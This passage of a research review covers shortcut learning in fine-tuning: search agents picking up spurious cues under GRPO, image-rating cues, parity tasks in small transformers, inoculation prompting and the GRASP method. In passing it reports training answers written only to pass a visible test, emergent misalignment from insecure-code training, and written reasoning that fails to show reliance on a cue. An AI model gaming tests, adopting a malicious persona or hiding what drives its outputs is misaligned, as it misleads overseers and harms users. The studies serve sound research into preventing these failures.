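| "[REFERENCE]" | +7.7 | +20.1 |

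Before training, the model almost never searched on maths problems, and the cues changed its search rate by less than half a point. In models trained on the same questions without a cue, adding one at test time changed the rate by less than two points. The cue therefore had to be correlated with the factual questions in training to trigger searches. Its meaning alone was not enough, even after the model had learned to search.

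### Reliability and the 80% threshold

Yang and colleagues then varied the reliability of the "answer" tags, meaning the share of questions with these tags that were factual. The counterexamples were maths problems with the same tags. Because the two kinds of question were equally common, tags that were 50% reliable would not indicate which kind a question was.

| Reliability | Search rate on DeepMath, with / without the cue | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
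|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | 13.4% / 1.3% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 13.5% / 1.8% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.5% / 0.1% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 3.3% / 1.2% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The extra searches disappear somewhere between 80% and 70%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may amplify a correlation only above a threshold. The models trained without a cue varied by only about two points, so the drop of nearly 12 points on DeepMath is unlikely to be measurement error.

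The sharp change between 70% and 80% could still be an accident of training. Each row is a single run, and some runs may pick up the habit by chance while others don't, as happened with the 100 copies of BERT tested on HANS. The GSM8K column comes from the same six models, so it can't correct for an unlucky run. If the 70% run was unusually good or the 80% run unusually bad, the true curve could be a gradual slope. Several runs at each reliability between 65% and 85% would settle this.

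Training was also short, at 30 steps of 64 questions each, so the model saw each question about twice. Longer training might let the counterexamples correct the habit, as it did for BERT on HANS, or it might strengthen the habit at lower reliabilities. Yang and colleagues varied the reliability of only one cue, and they leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues or larger training runs. The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for its threshold, because the effect appeared with all three cues and on both sets of problems.

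A threshold near 80% is lower than the midpoints for models fine-tuned on annotated maths questions, but a midpoint is the point where a model follows the cue half the time. The agents never came close to following the cue that often on DeepMath, where even a perfectly reliable cue led them to search on less than a quarter of the problems.

By the p = q benchmark, these agents should have ignored the cue whenever it was less than perfectly reliable. A maths problem is easy to tell from a factual question by reading it, so q is close to 100%. But the benchmark assumes that the model does worse when it follows a wrong cue.

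### Why rewarding the right answer leaves the habit in place

An unnecessary search often costs the agent nothing. It can search, ignore the results, solve the problem and earn the full reward. Yang and colleagues write the chance of a reward on question x as

P(reward | x) = Σ P(tool | x) · P(reward | x, tool),

where the sum runs over the tools the agent might choose. If it is equally likely to solve a maths problem with or without a search, then changing how often it searches leaves the total the same. Training has no reason to push the search rate up or down.

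In an invented example, an agent makes eight attempts at a maths problem that carries the cue. It searches in four attempts and gets two of them right, and it also gets two right of the four without a search. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the two updates that make searching more likely cancel the two that make it less likely. A supervised classifier that followed the cue here would give a wrong label and be corrected, whereas counterexamples like this one correct the agent only to the extent that searching makes it fail.

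When the cue was 100% reliable, no maths problems in training contained it, so training could not have corrected the agent for searching on such problems, even if searching did some harm.

The habit can have little effect on accuracy. The web index line raised the trained agent's search rate on GSM8K from 1% to 40% of problems, but accuracy was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it. When the "answer" tags were present, the search rate on GSM8K was 9.5 points higher and accuracy was 11.8 points lower. The extra searches cannot explain that whole drop, because even if each one had turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would have fallen by only 9.5 points. Someone who checks only final answers would therefore miss the habit in the first case and could misread the drop in the second.

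Rewarding only the final answer can lead to unnecessary tool calls even without a cue, and when there is a cue, it determines where those calls occur. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), this kind of training raised the number of rounds of tool calls by a Qwen2.5 model of the same size from 2.2 to 6.8, above the paper's estimate of the most a correct solution should need.

### Why only some cues became shortcuts

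Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They attached cues that suggest programming, such as "[CODE]" or the first line of a Python script, to the maths problems, and then tested whether these cues led to unnecessary Python calls on factual questions. The cues were as reliable as before, but the largest increase in such calls was 5.2 points, and models trained without any cue showed increases of up to 5.3.

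They attribute the difference to what the agent learned during training. Its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. GRPO had rewarded many successful searches, so the agent could learn to associate searching with the cue. It had made little progress with Python, so it had no similar new habit for a cue to trigger.

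But the programming cues might have been weaker. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the two sets of cues, which gave four combinations. The table shows the range of extra tool calls, in percentage points, across three cues and two test sets.

| | Cue on factual questions; extra searches on maths | Cue on maths problems; extra Python calls on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cue suggests searching | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
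| Cue suggests programming | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

A strong shortcut formed in only one of the four cells, where the agent had learned to use the tool and the cue's meaning matched it. In the top right cell, search cues attached to maths problems had no clear effect, which supports the explanation based on learning. But search cues don't suggest Python, so this cell differs from the successful one in the cue's meaning as well as in what the agent had learned. The bottom left cell shows that learning to use a tool was not enough. The agent had learned to search, and the programming cues were perfectly reliable signs of a factual question, but they caused almost no extra searches.

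This differs from the multiple-choice experiments, in which a nonsense word worked as well as "Reward". The annotation in those experiments supplied the answer, so a model that followed it had nothing else to learn. In the tool-choice experiments, the factual questions already showed that a search would help, and the cue added little. Whether the agent uses the cue may then depend on a familiar association between the cue and the tool. Yang and colleagues did not include a meaningless cue, which would have tested this.

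They conclude more generally that an agent may become more open to shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. Their evidence compares only two tools and two kinds of question. "Better" is also ambiguous, because it could mean more skilled or more improved. The model could already solve about 90% of GSM8K problems before training, and search differed from Python in how much the agent improved during training. An agent that was already skilled with a tool and had little left to learn might therefore not form the shortcut.

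### A penalty for unnecessary tool calls

Since the reward for the final answer ignores the choice of tool, Yang and colleagues added a reward that depends on it. After each call, another language model, GPT-5 Nano, received the question, the name of the tool and what the agent had sent to it. It then judged whether a competent model could have answered the question correctly without that tool. If so, the call was unnecessary and cost the agent 0.5:

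total reward = reward for the final answer − 0.5 · number of unnecessary calls.

A right answer then gets a reward of 0.5 after one unnecessary search and 0 after two. In the invented example with eight attempts, right answers would now get 0.5 with a search and 1 without one, while wrong answers would get −0.5 with a search and 0 without one. Searching lowers the reward whether the answer is right or wrong, so GRPO makes searching less likely on that problem.

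With this *tool-necessity reward*, the extra searches fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 points for all three search cues on both sets of maths problems. Accuracy on those problems stayed about the same as in models trained without a cue, or improved.

The penalty stopped the agent from searching on maths problems with the cue, even though training contained no such problems. The agent may have learned to search only when a question requires it, or it may have learned to search less in general, or not at all. The results on maths problems cannot distinguish these explanations, because those problems need almost no searches. Yang and colleagues do not report how the agent did on factual questions after training with the penalty, which would show whether it still searched when it needed to. Losing necessary searches is a realistic concern, because *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong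 penalties early in training can discourage a model from trying tools and lead it to avoid them.

The method also depends on the judge, GPT-5 Nano, which has an easy task when the choice is between a web search and a maths problem. It would be harder to judge whether a model needs to look up a fact it might remember, and any cue that influenced the judge could become a new shortcut for the agent. Still, the penalty doesn't require anyone to know the cue beforehand, unlike methods such as group DRO that need group labels.

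### Image-quality ratings with a correlated cue

In the image quality experiment described in the first section, the cue affected the answer itself. Li and colleagues also used GRPO, rewarding the model when its rating was close enough to the average human rating. For each cue, the model trained on the correlation and its control with shuffled cues were trained on the same images in the same order, so the difference between them measures fairly directly what the model learned from the correlation.

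The first two columns of numbers below show the correlated model's rank correlation with human ratings minus its control's. One column is for cues aligned with quality, as in training, and the other is for reversed cues. The last column shows how much the correlated model's average rating changes when the cue on the same picture switches from the low-quality version to the high-quality one.

| Cue in the prompt | Aligned | Reversed | Change in rating |
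|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| "Good" or "bad" image source | +0.06 | −0.85 | 1.36 |
| Suggested rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | +0.06 | −0.83 | 1.37 |
| Neutral sentence, eight times or once | +0.07 | −0.23 | 0.59 |

Every correlated model did better than its control when the cue was aligned and worse when the cue was reversed. Li and colleagues measure reliance on the cue by subtracting the difference between model and control in the reversed test from the difference in the aligned test. A model that had only become better at judging pictures would have the same advantage in both tests and score zero. The four models scored between 0.05 and 0.90.

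The gain from an aligned cue does not reliably predict the harm from reversing it. The repeated sentence gave the largest gain, but reversing it did much less harm than reversing the suggested rating.

The model learned to use the repeated sentence and the letters even though they have no meaning related to quality. In the tool experiment, the model did not learn to use the mismatched cues. The results differ perhaps because a cue that helps predict the rating directly increases the reward. Cues that explicitly describe the quality had a much stronger effect, so meaning mattered in both experiments.

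Some of that effect existed before training. When the suggested ratings were reversed, the original model's correlation with human ratings was −0.32, worse than after training with correlated suggestions. When the source descriptions were reversed, however, training with correlated descriptions lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.41 to about zero. The controls hardly responded to either cue. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen or remove a model's response to a cue, depending on whether the cue helps it earn the reward. Li and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, but the effects of the two cues that state quality are too large for this to matter much.

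These models write out their reasoning before giving a rating, but reading it may not reveal a shortcut. In a separate experiment without cues, Li and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with what it had written about a different picture. Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.05. After training with the same type of reward, it lowered the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.81. The trained model's ratings depended much less on its written reasoning, so sensible reasoning about a picture would be weak evidence that the rating had not come from a cue.

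## Small transformers that generalise better when the shortcut is more reliable

In most of the experiments so far, models relied more on a shortcut when it was more reliable. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a case where higher reliability made some models more likely to learn the intended rule. The models are tiny transformers (the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots) with one or two layers. They were not pre-trained, so they had to learn everything about the task from the biased data.

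### Adding five numbers

Each input is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19. The model has to say whether their sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. These two invented sequences differ only in the last number:

| Sequence | Sum | Largest number | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 15, 2, 9 | 37 (odd) | 15 (odd) | right |
| 4, 7, 15, 2, 8 | 36 (even) | 15 (odd) | wrong |

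Changing any one number from odd to even changes the answer, so the intended rule needs all five numbers. The shortcut needs only one.

Every training set had 16,384 sequences, so raising the shortcut's reliability from 50% to 90% cut the number of counterexamples from 8,192 to about 1,640. Chou and Hoang trained each model for 15,000 passes through the data and tested it every 100 passes on 2,048 new sequences where the shortcut was always wrong. A model that follows the shortcut gets none of these right, and one that guesses gets about half. A run counted as a success if the model got all 2,048 right in at least one test.

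They varied the number of layers and the number of *attention heads* in each layer. Attention heads combine information from different positions in the sequence. The table shows how many of 30 runs with different random seeds succeeded.

| Model | 50% reliable | 70% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 (33%) | 2 (7%) | 0 (0%) |
| One layer, two heads | 3 (10%) | 3 (10%) | 1 (3%) |
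| Two layers, one head | 3 (10%) | 8 (27%) | 16 (53%) |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 (0%) | 13 (43%) | 23 (77%) |

A difference between 0 and 23 successes in 30 runs is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect also appeared when the shortcut was whether the first number was odd or even. With that shortcut, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs, while no one-layer model succeeded in more than a third.

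Many of the successes did not last. Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with stronger *weight decay*, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. At 90% reliability, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs solved the test at some point, but 15 of them later fell back to nearly always following the shortcut. Some runs with the weaker setting also got worse after succeeding, so the 77% in the table is the share that ever solved the test. Anyone who wanted to stop training at the right moment would need counterexamples to test on.

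### Three classes

In another version, the label was the remainder when the sum was divided by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. The shortcut is then uninformative when its reliability is one third. A reliability of 15% is well below that, so the shortcut still carries information.

| Model | 15% reliable | 33% reliable | 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 23% | 37% | 37% |
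| One layer, two heads | 30% | 0% | 7% |
| Two layers, one head | 83% | 0% | 80% |
| Two layers, two heads | 93% | 0% | 90% |

Making the shortcut either more or less reliable than the uninformative level helped the two-layer models, so the shortcut had to carry information but did not have to be right most of the time.

The advantage of a second layer is less general. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, the smallest model did best, succeeding in 50% of runs at a reliability of 50%. No two-layer model succeeded in more than 27% of runs at any reliability. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

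### The proposed mechanism

Chou and Hoang attribute the main result to *shortcut saturation*:

1. The model learns the shortcut early, and soon gets nearly all the majority examples right and nearly all the counterexamples wrong.
2. The loss on the majority becomes small, so those examples have little further effect on the parameters.
3. The counterexamples still have a high loss and produce large gradients, which are the changes to the parameters that would reduce the loss fastest.
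4. In a model with enough capacity, these gradients reorganise the attention heads so that they use all five numbers.

At 50% reliability there is no shortcut to learn, so the process never starts. In a one-layer model, the shortcut and the intended rule compete for the same parameters, and the model usually learns the shortcut.

The models' attention patterns fit parts of this account. When the shortcut was 90% reliable, the two-layer, two-head models at first developed heads that attended most to the largest numbers. Models that eventually succeeded moved away from this pattern, and by the end of training they placed 22% of their attention on the largest number in a sample sequence, compared with 62% for the unsuccessful models. The improvement on counterexamples began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes into training.

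This evidence is correlational. Chou and Hoang did not, for instance, weaken the counterexamples' gradients to see whether the models then kept using the shortcut. The mechanism also works only if the model does not memorise the counterexamples. Bayat and colleagues found that memorising removes the incentive to learn a general rule.

### How strongly the counterexamples push

The size of the imbalance between the two kinds of gradient follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model uses only the shortcut and gives probability c to the answer it points to. If the shortcut's reliability is p, the average loss is

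−p · ln c − (1 − p) · ln(1 − c),

which is smallest when c = p. The best model of this kind is therefore 90% confident when the shortcut is 90% reliable. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give the same result as odds of p/(1 − p) in favour of the shortcut's answer.

With this loss, the push that an example exerts on the model's output is one minus the probability given to the correct label. At p = 0.9:

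| | Majority example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct label | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Push per example | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of the training data | 90% | 10% |
| Push per example × share | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Each counterexample pushes p/(1 − p) times as hard as a majority example, or nine times here. Chou and Hoang compared the gradients from two equally large sets of new sequences, one where the shortcut was always right and one where it was always wrong. Their measurements at the end of training show how much stronger the gradient from the second set was:

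| Reliability | p/(1 − p) | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 8.8 | 16.8 |

The one-layer models match the calculation closely, as they should if they use only the shortcut. But none of them solved the task at 90% reliability, so a ninefold ratio is not enough to make a model abandon the shortcut. The ratio of 16.8 is an average across runs, with a standard deviation of 12.7. Most of those runs had already solved the task before the measurement, so the larger ratio may have resulted from the reorganisation rather than caused it.

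The last row of the earlier table raises a bigger problem for the mechanism. In the actual training data, counterexamples are nine times as rare as examples that fit the shortcut, so the two groups push equally hard in total. Their opposing pushes on the shortcut cancel, which lets the model keep relying on it, while their pushes towards the intended rule add up to 0.18. On balanced data, a model that has learned nothing gives each answer a probability of one half, and the total push is 0.5. Learning the shortcut therefore reduces the push towards the intended rule to 36% of that level. Qiu and colleagues derive the general factor, 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 1.

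The counterexamples make up only a tenth of the data but supply half of the gradient towards the rule. That gradient is still weaker overall than it would be on balanced data, so the gradient ratio alone cannot explain why the models generalised better when the shortcut was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable.

The three-class results also fit the saturation account poorly. A model that uses only the shortcut can be right at most 50% of the time when the shortcut is 50% reliable, and at most 42.5% when it is 15% reliable. Its loss on the majority would be far from zero in both settings, yet the two-layer models did best in them.

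### What goes wrong at 50%

At 50% reliability, the largest number does not help predict the label, and the models did not rely on it. The two-layer, two-head models ended with only 8% of their attention on it. They failed because they never learned to tell whether the sum was odd or even.

Such rules are hard for neural networks to learn from balanced data. If you know four of the five numbers, both labels are still equally likely, so the network can't start from a partial rule that beats chance. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers on a similar task with strings of 18 bits and found that they failed in two ways. With 2,400 training examples, the model fitted 99% of them but got only 54% of new examples right. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, it got only 51% right even in training. Chou and Hoang's models could have failed either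 way.

An informative shortcut might help by getting the model to learn which integers are odd and which are even, the missing first step that the intended rule also requires. At 90% reliability, even a single position in the sequence carries some information about the label. Each position holds the largest number about a fifth of the time, so the parity of its number agrees with the label in roughly 58% of the training examples, compared with 50% when the shortcut is 50% reliable.

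Chou and Hoang's measurements are consistent with this explanation. They measured how well each attention head's output separated odd from even integers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. At 90% reliability, the two-layer, two-head models scored 0.80 when their focus on large numbers was strongest, before most of them had solved the task. At 50% reliability, the score was 0.29 at the corresponding point and no higher at the end. The one-layer, one-head models reached 0.74 at 90% reliability but still failed the task, so separating odd from even numbers was not enough. A second layer may have made it easier to combine the five numbers.

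The explanation would also cover the three-class task, where any reliability other than one third links the first number's remainder to the label. It is still a guess, but one could test it by teaching a model which integers are odd before training it at 50% reliability. If the shortcut helps mainly by teaching the model which integers are odd, the disadvantage of balanced data should shrink or disappear.

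Balanced data were not a problem in an easier version of the task, where the integers ranged only from 0 to 10. The two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all ten runs at every shortcut reliability, including 50%.

### Related tasks where the shortcut hurts

The result depends on how the shortcut relates to the intended rule. Qiu and colleagues also used rules about odd and even counts, but their shortcut and intended rule depended on separate parts of the input, so learning one didn't help the network learn the other. They trained fully connected networks on a constant supply of new examples. The networks took longer to learn the intended rule when the shortcut was more reliable. Training time changed little until reliability passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Even at 99% reliability, the network eventually learned the rule perfectly.

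In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied the simplest rule of this kind, whether two bits differ, with a third bit as the shortcut. They proved that if counterexamples become rare enough as the number of input bits grows, a two-layer network's accuracy on them tends to zero. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

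For a shortcut of fixed reliability, they analysed a single idealised neuron that has already learned the shortcut. The weight on the intended feature then grows at the rate

2p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The first factor is the total push calculated above, 0.18 at p = 0.9. The second is larger for a more reliable shortcut, because learning the shortcut increases the neuron's influence on the output, which also strengthens the gradient on the intended feature. The rate is 0.36 at 70% reliability, 0.40 at 90% and 0.09 at 99%. In this model, a fairly reliable shortcut might therefore speed up learning slightly, while an extremely reliable one slows it down. The formula is unreliable at 50%, where it gives zero only because it leaves out any growth in the neuron's influence that does not come from the shortcut. In a simulation of a full network, however, a 90% reliable shortcut still strongly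 suppressed the intended feature.

### Whether to balance the groups

Common advice is to balance the groups, for example by deleting majority examples. Chou and Hoang point out that this moves the data towards the level where the shortcut is uninformative, which is where their two-layer models did worst. They did not test deletion, reweighting or group DRO. Their balanced training sets were as large as the others, whereas deleting majority examples from a 90% reliable set would leave about 3,280 of the 16,384 sequences. The loss of data could also hurt a model that has to learn a hard rule from scratch.

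Training on imbalanced data first and balanced data afterwards may keep both benefits. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied data in which a small share of the inputs are skewed, meaning that most of their bits have the same value. They proved that a network can learn a rule about odd and even counts in fewer steps if it sees the skewed inputs first. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) reports that skewed inputs reveal which bits matter, but that training on them alone leaves the network with errors on balanced inputs. Skewed inputs are not the same as a correlated shortcut, but refitting the last layer on balanced data follows a similar order, and Qiu and colleagues found that it consistently improved accuracy in their experiments. Nobody has tried it on the five-number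 task.

A pre-trained model that already represents the intended feature should need much less help from a shortcut, because it only has to learn to use that feature. On Waterbirds, the pre-trained network did far better on its worst group when the background was 50% reliable than when it was 95% reliable. When Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3 on just 1,119 science questions, it did well without relying on an annotation that was right half the time but still somewhat informative.

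The image-quality experiment by Li and colleagues is a closer comparison because its shuffled cues carried no information. The pre-trained model learned the task with shuffled cues, and it did worse on reversed cues after training with correlated cues than after training with shuffled ones.

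## Changing the fine-tuning method or the training prompt

If developers can't balance the groups or shuffle a cue in the training data, they can still change how training scores the model's outputs, what the training prompt says, or how the model's weights can change.

### Supervised and preference-based training

*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO) is a third method, besides supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. It trains on single answers marked as good or bad, so it learns from bad answers, as DPO does, but doesn't need each one paired with a better answer.

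For a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ(β · [ln(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two answers matters. If both begin with the same stock phrase, the phrase cancels out, whereas SFT would teach the model to write it. If only the better answers begin with the phrase, DPO can learn it as a shortcut too.

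In 2025, researchers compared the three methods on maths problems, writing under constraints and questions about documents. They created artificial correlations of 10% and 90% and studied two kinds of flaw. *Feature ambiguity*, the kind of shortcut covered so far, occurs when an irrelevant feature accompanies correct answers, so the data do not show which feature matters. *Distributional narrowness* occurs when the examples cover only a small part of the task, so a rule that works there may fail elsewhere.

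The higher level often made the models worse, but not in every setting. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on maths, while SFT did better on tasks that required using a lot of context. Preference tuning is therefore not a general remedy for shortcuts, which fits Jia and Wu's finding that Qwen3 also came to depend on the annotation when trained with DPO.

### Telling the model to use the shortcut

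*Inoculation prompting* leaves the training answers unchanged but adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt. The request is left out at test time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on a shortcut in restaurant reviews.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. Each prompt also listed the topics the review mentioned, such as food or service. They filtered the data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings. One of the training instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

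The conditions ranked as follows, averaged over at least ten training runs each:

| Training data | Training prompt | Accuracy on reversed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | Neutral | Highest |
| Correlation | Best inoculation instruction | Recovers most of the accuracy lost to the correlation |
| Correlation | Worst inoculation instruction | Well above the two conditions below |
| Correlation | Neutral, with a corrective instruction at test time | Close to the condition below |
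| Correlation | Neutral | Low |

The inoculated model also did much better than Llama did before fine-tuning, so it had learned something useful about rating reviews from the flawed data. The shortcut only shows which half of the scale a rating is in, so the model still has to read the review to tell a 3 from a 4, or a 0 from a 2.

The instruction has to describe the right shortcut. Instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse. Calling ambiance a category, as the prompt did, also helped, as did describing the correlation instead of telling the model to rate certain reviews higher. Inoculation again did better than the other methods in a second version, where the shortcut was whether a review mentioned food and the prompt did not list topics.

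### Why the instruction can weaken the habit

According to a post on the AI company Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the instruction removes the pressure to internalise the behaviour. If the model uses ambiance when told to, its answers already fit the shortcut in the training data, so training is less likely to make it use ambiance by default.

Wichers and colleagues sketch this in a formula. Let T* be the amount of reliance on the shortcut that the training data reward, and let T_s be the original model's reliance when it receives the instruction. After training, reliance without the instruction changes by

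k · (T* − T_s),

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. The following numbers are invented, with k = 1 and an original reliance of 10% without any instruction:

| | Weak instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance the data reward | 90% | 90% |
| Original model's reliance with the instruction | 30% | 80% |
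| Change during training | +60 points | +10 points |
| Final reliance without the instruction | 70% | 20% |

An instruction that makes the original model rely more on the shortcut should therefore give better protection. In the review experiment, instructions that increased this reliance more tended to produce higher accuracy after training, with a correlation of 0.90. In three other experiments, on different unwanted behaviours, the corresponding correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

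The formula also predicts that if the instruction brings out the wanted behaviour as well, the model will learn less of that behaviour. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playful answers during training kept the model from becoming playful by default, but also from becoming more empathetic, since playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. When the training answers were playful and brief instead, asking for brevity prevented nearly all of the unwanted brevity and kept most of the playfulness.

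An inoculation instruction agrees with the training data, unlike Jia and Wu's failed instruction to ignore the annotation, a cue that was right on every training example. It also differs from instructions that name the intended feature, which worked in the Redwood contests, because it names the shortcut.

### Partly reliable shortcuts and mixed data

The link between ambiance and high ratings had no exceptions in training, so the experiment does not show how well inoculation works when p is below 1. If the link were 90% reliable, a model that obeyed the instruction would get the other 10% of those reviews wrong, and training would push it to rely on ambiance less. The formula suggests this could help, because if the instruction produces more reliance than the training data rewards, the change is negative and the model ends up less reliant on ambiance than it was originally. But the model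 might instead memorise the exceptions or learn to disregard the instruction. Wichers and colleagues did not vary the shortcut's reliability.

They did mix flawed and correct examples in a different task, where the flawed answers were programs written only to pass a visible test. When half the training answers were flawed, every inoculation instruction they tried produced a model that got better results than the original.

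*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, examined a more lopsided mixture, in which 95% of the answers had both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% were clean, with only the wanted one. Putting the inoculation instruction on every example left substantial *leakage*, meaning that the unwanted trait still appeared where it should not. *Stratified inoculation* puts the instruction only on the examples with the unwanted trait, gives the clean ones other prompts, and repeats the clean ones until they make up a quarter of the training data. This reduced leakage to about the level of models trained only on clean examples.

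*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the methods on three models. The table gives leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 and the percentage of the wanted trait that the model retained.

| Training | Leakage, Qwen | Leakage, Gemma | Leakage, OLMo | Retained, Qwen | Retained, Gemma | Retained, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Plain inoculation | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 19% | 14% | 26% |
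| Reworded instructions | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 72% | 23% | 45% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 96% | 77% | 49% |

Plain inoculation reduced leakage in two of the models, but all three lost much of the wanted trait. Riché and Warncke (2026) offer a reason in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. When every training example contains the same fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, the model may show the trained traits only when that prompt is present. Removing the prompt then suppresses both wanted and unwanted traits. Rewording the instruction from example to example restores the wanted trait but also some of the unwanted one. The Qwen results in the table show the same trade-off.

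This effect cannot explain the whole result on restaurant reviews. The instructions about shoe size and ambiance were both absent at test time, yet the one about shoe size worked much worse. High accuracy on reversed reviews also requires the intended rating skill, so that skill must have carried over to test time.

The clean examples in these mixtures resemble counterexamples, but the studies concern traits of an answer, such as its style, rather than a cue that predicts a label. Applying stratified inoculation to a partly reliable shortcut would require sorting the training examples by whether the shortcut predicts the correct label, which takes much the same information as group labels.

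A user's prompt could also make an inoculated model use the shortcut again. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated model at test time that reviews about ambiance had higher ratings, its accuracy fell, which indicates that it relied more on ambiance.

### Blocking one direction of the weight change

An inoculation instruction has to name the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find it in the weights instead. Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice:

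1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, and record how much each weight matrix has changed.
2. Break each change into simple components, and keep the largest. A component has a direction v, which the layer reads from its input, and a direction u, which it writes to its output.
3. Discard the first fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, remove the recorded component from the gradient.

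If g is the gradient for one weight matrix, and u and v have length 1, step 3 replaces it with

g − (uᵀ g v) · u vᵀ.

The number uᵀ g v measures how strongly the gradient points along the component. If u and v both pick out the first coordinate, for example, removing the component changes a gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) to one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). Training can still make every other change, and whatever the original model stored along that component stays in place.

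This depends on the largest component coming from the shortcut, not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the shortcut pushes the weights in nearly the same direction on every example, and that the task is complex, so its effect is spread over many directions. They also assume that the original model does not already predict the correlation, so the shortcut's push is stronger than the task's.

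Under these assumptions, they prove a lower bound on how well the component they find matches the shortcut. With enough data, the match is at least about

1 − 2m/(s·√r),

where s is the average strength of the shortcut's push, m is the size of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. A match of 1 is perfect. If the shortcut pushes twice as hard as the task and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8. If the task covers only one direction, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

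Some shortcuts covered earlier may not meet these conditions. Li and colleagues' original model already responded strongly to a suggested rating, so learning that cue might require only a small change to the weights. The task of choosing a letter in a multiple-choice test might also be concentrated in a few directions, and GRASP could then block the task.

A partly reliable shortcut also weakens the signal. Suppose its average push early in training is proportional to 2p − 1, as in the analysis of image classifiers, where p is the fraction of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The push is then 80% as strong as a fully reliable shortcut's at p = 0.9, but only 20% as strong at p = 0.6.

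### What GRASP removed

Two of the tests concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as a shortcut. The insecure code came from a prompt that described a malicious programmer, so a model can fit the data by adopting a malicious character in general.

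The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The model was trained to write insecure code, so the task score is the percentage of new programs that were insecure. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes chosen concepts from the model's activations during training. The "labelled direction" is a variant of GRASP that finds the component from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned.

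| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, first version | – | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, second version | – | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, one pass | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

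With the labelled direction, the misalignment returned in the second pass, perhaps because the model learned another way to represent the malicious character. With GRASP, it did not return even after a third pass.

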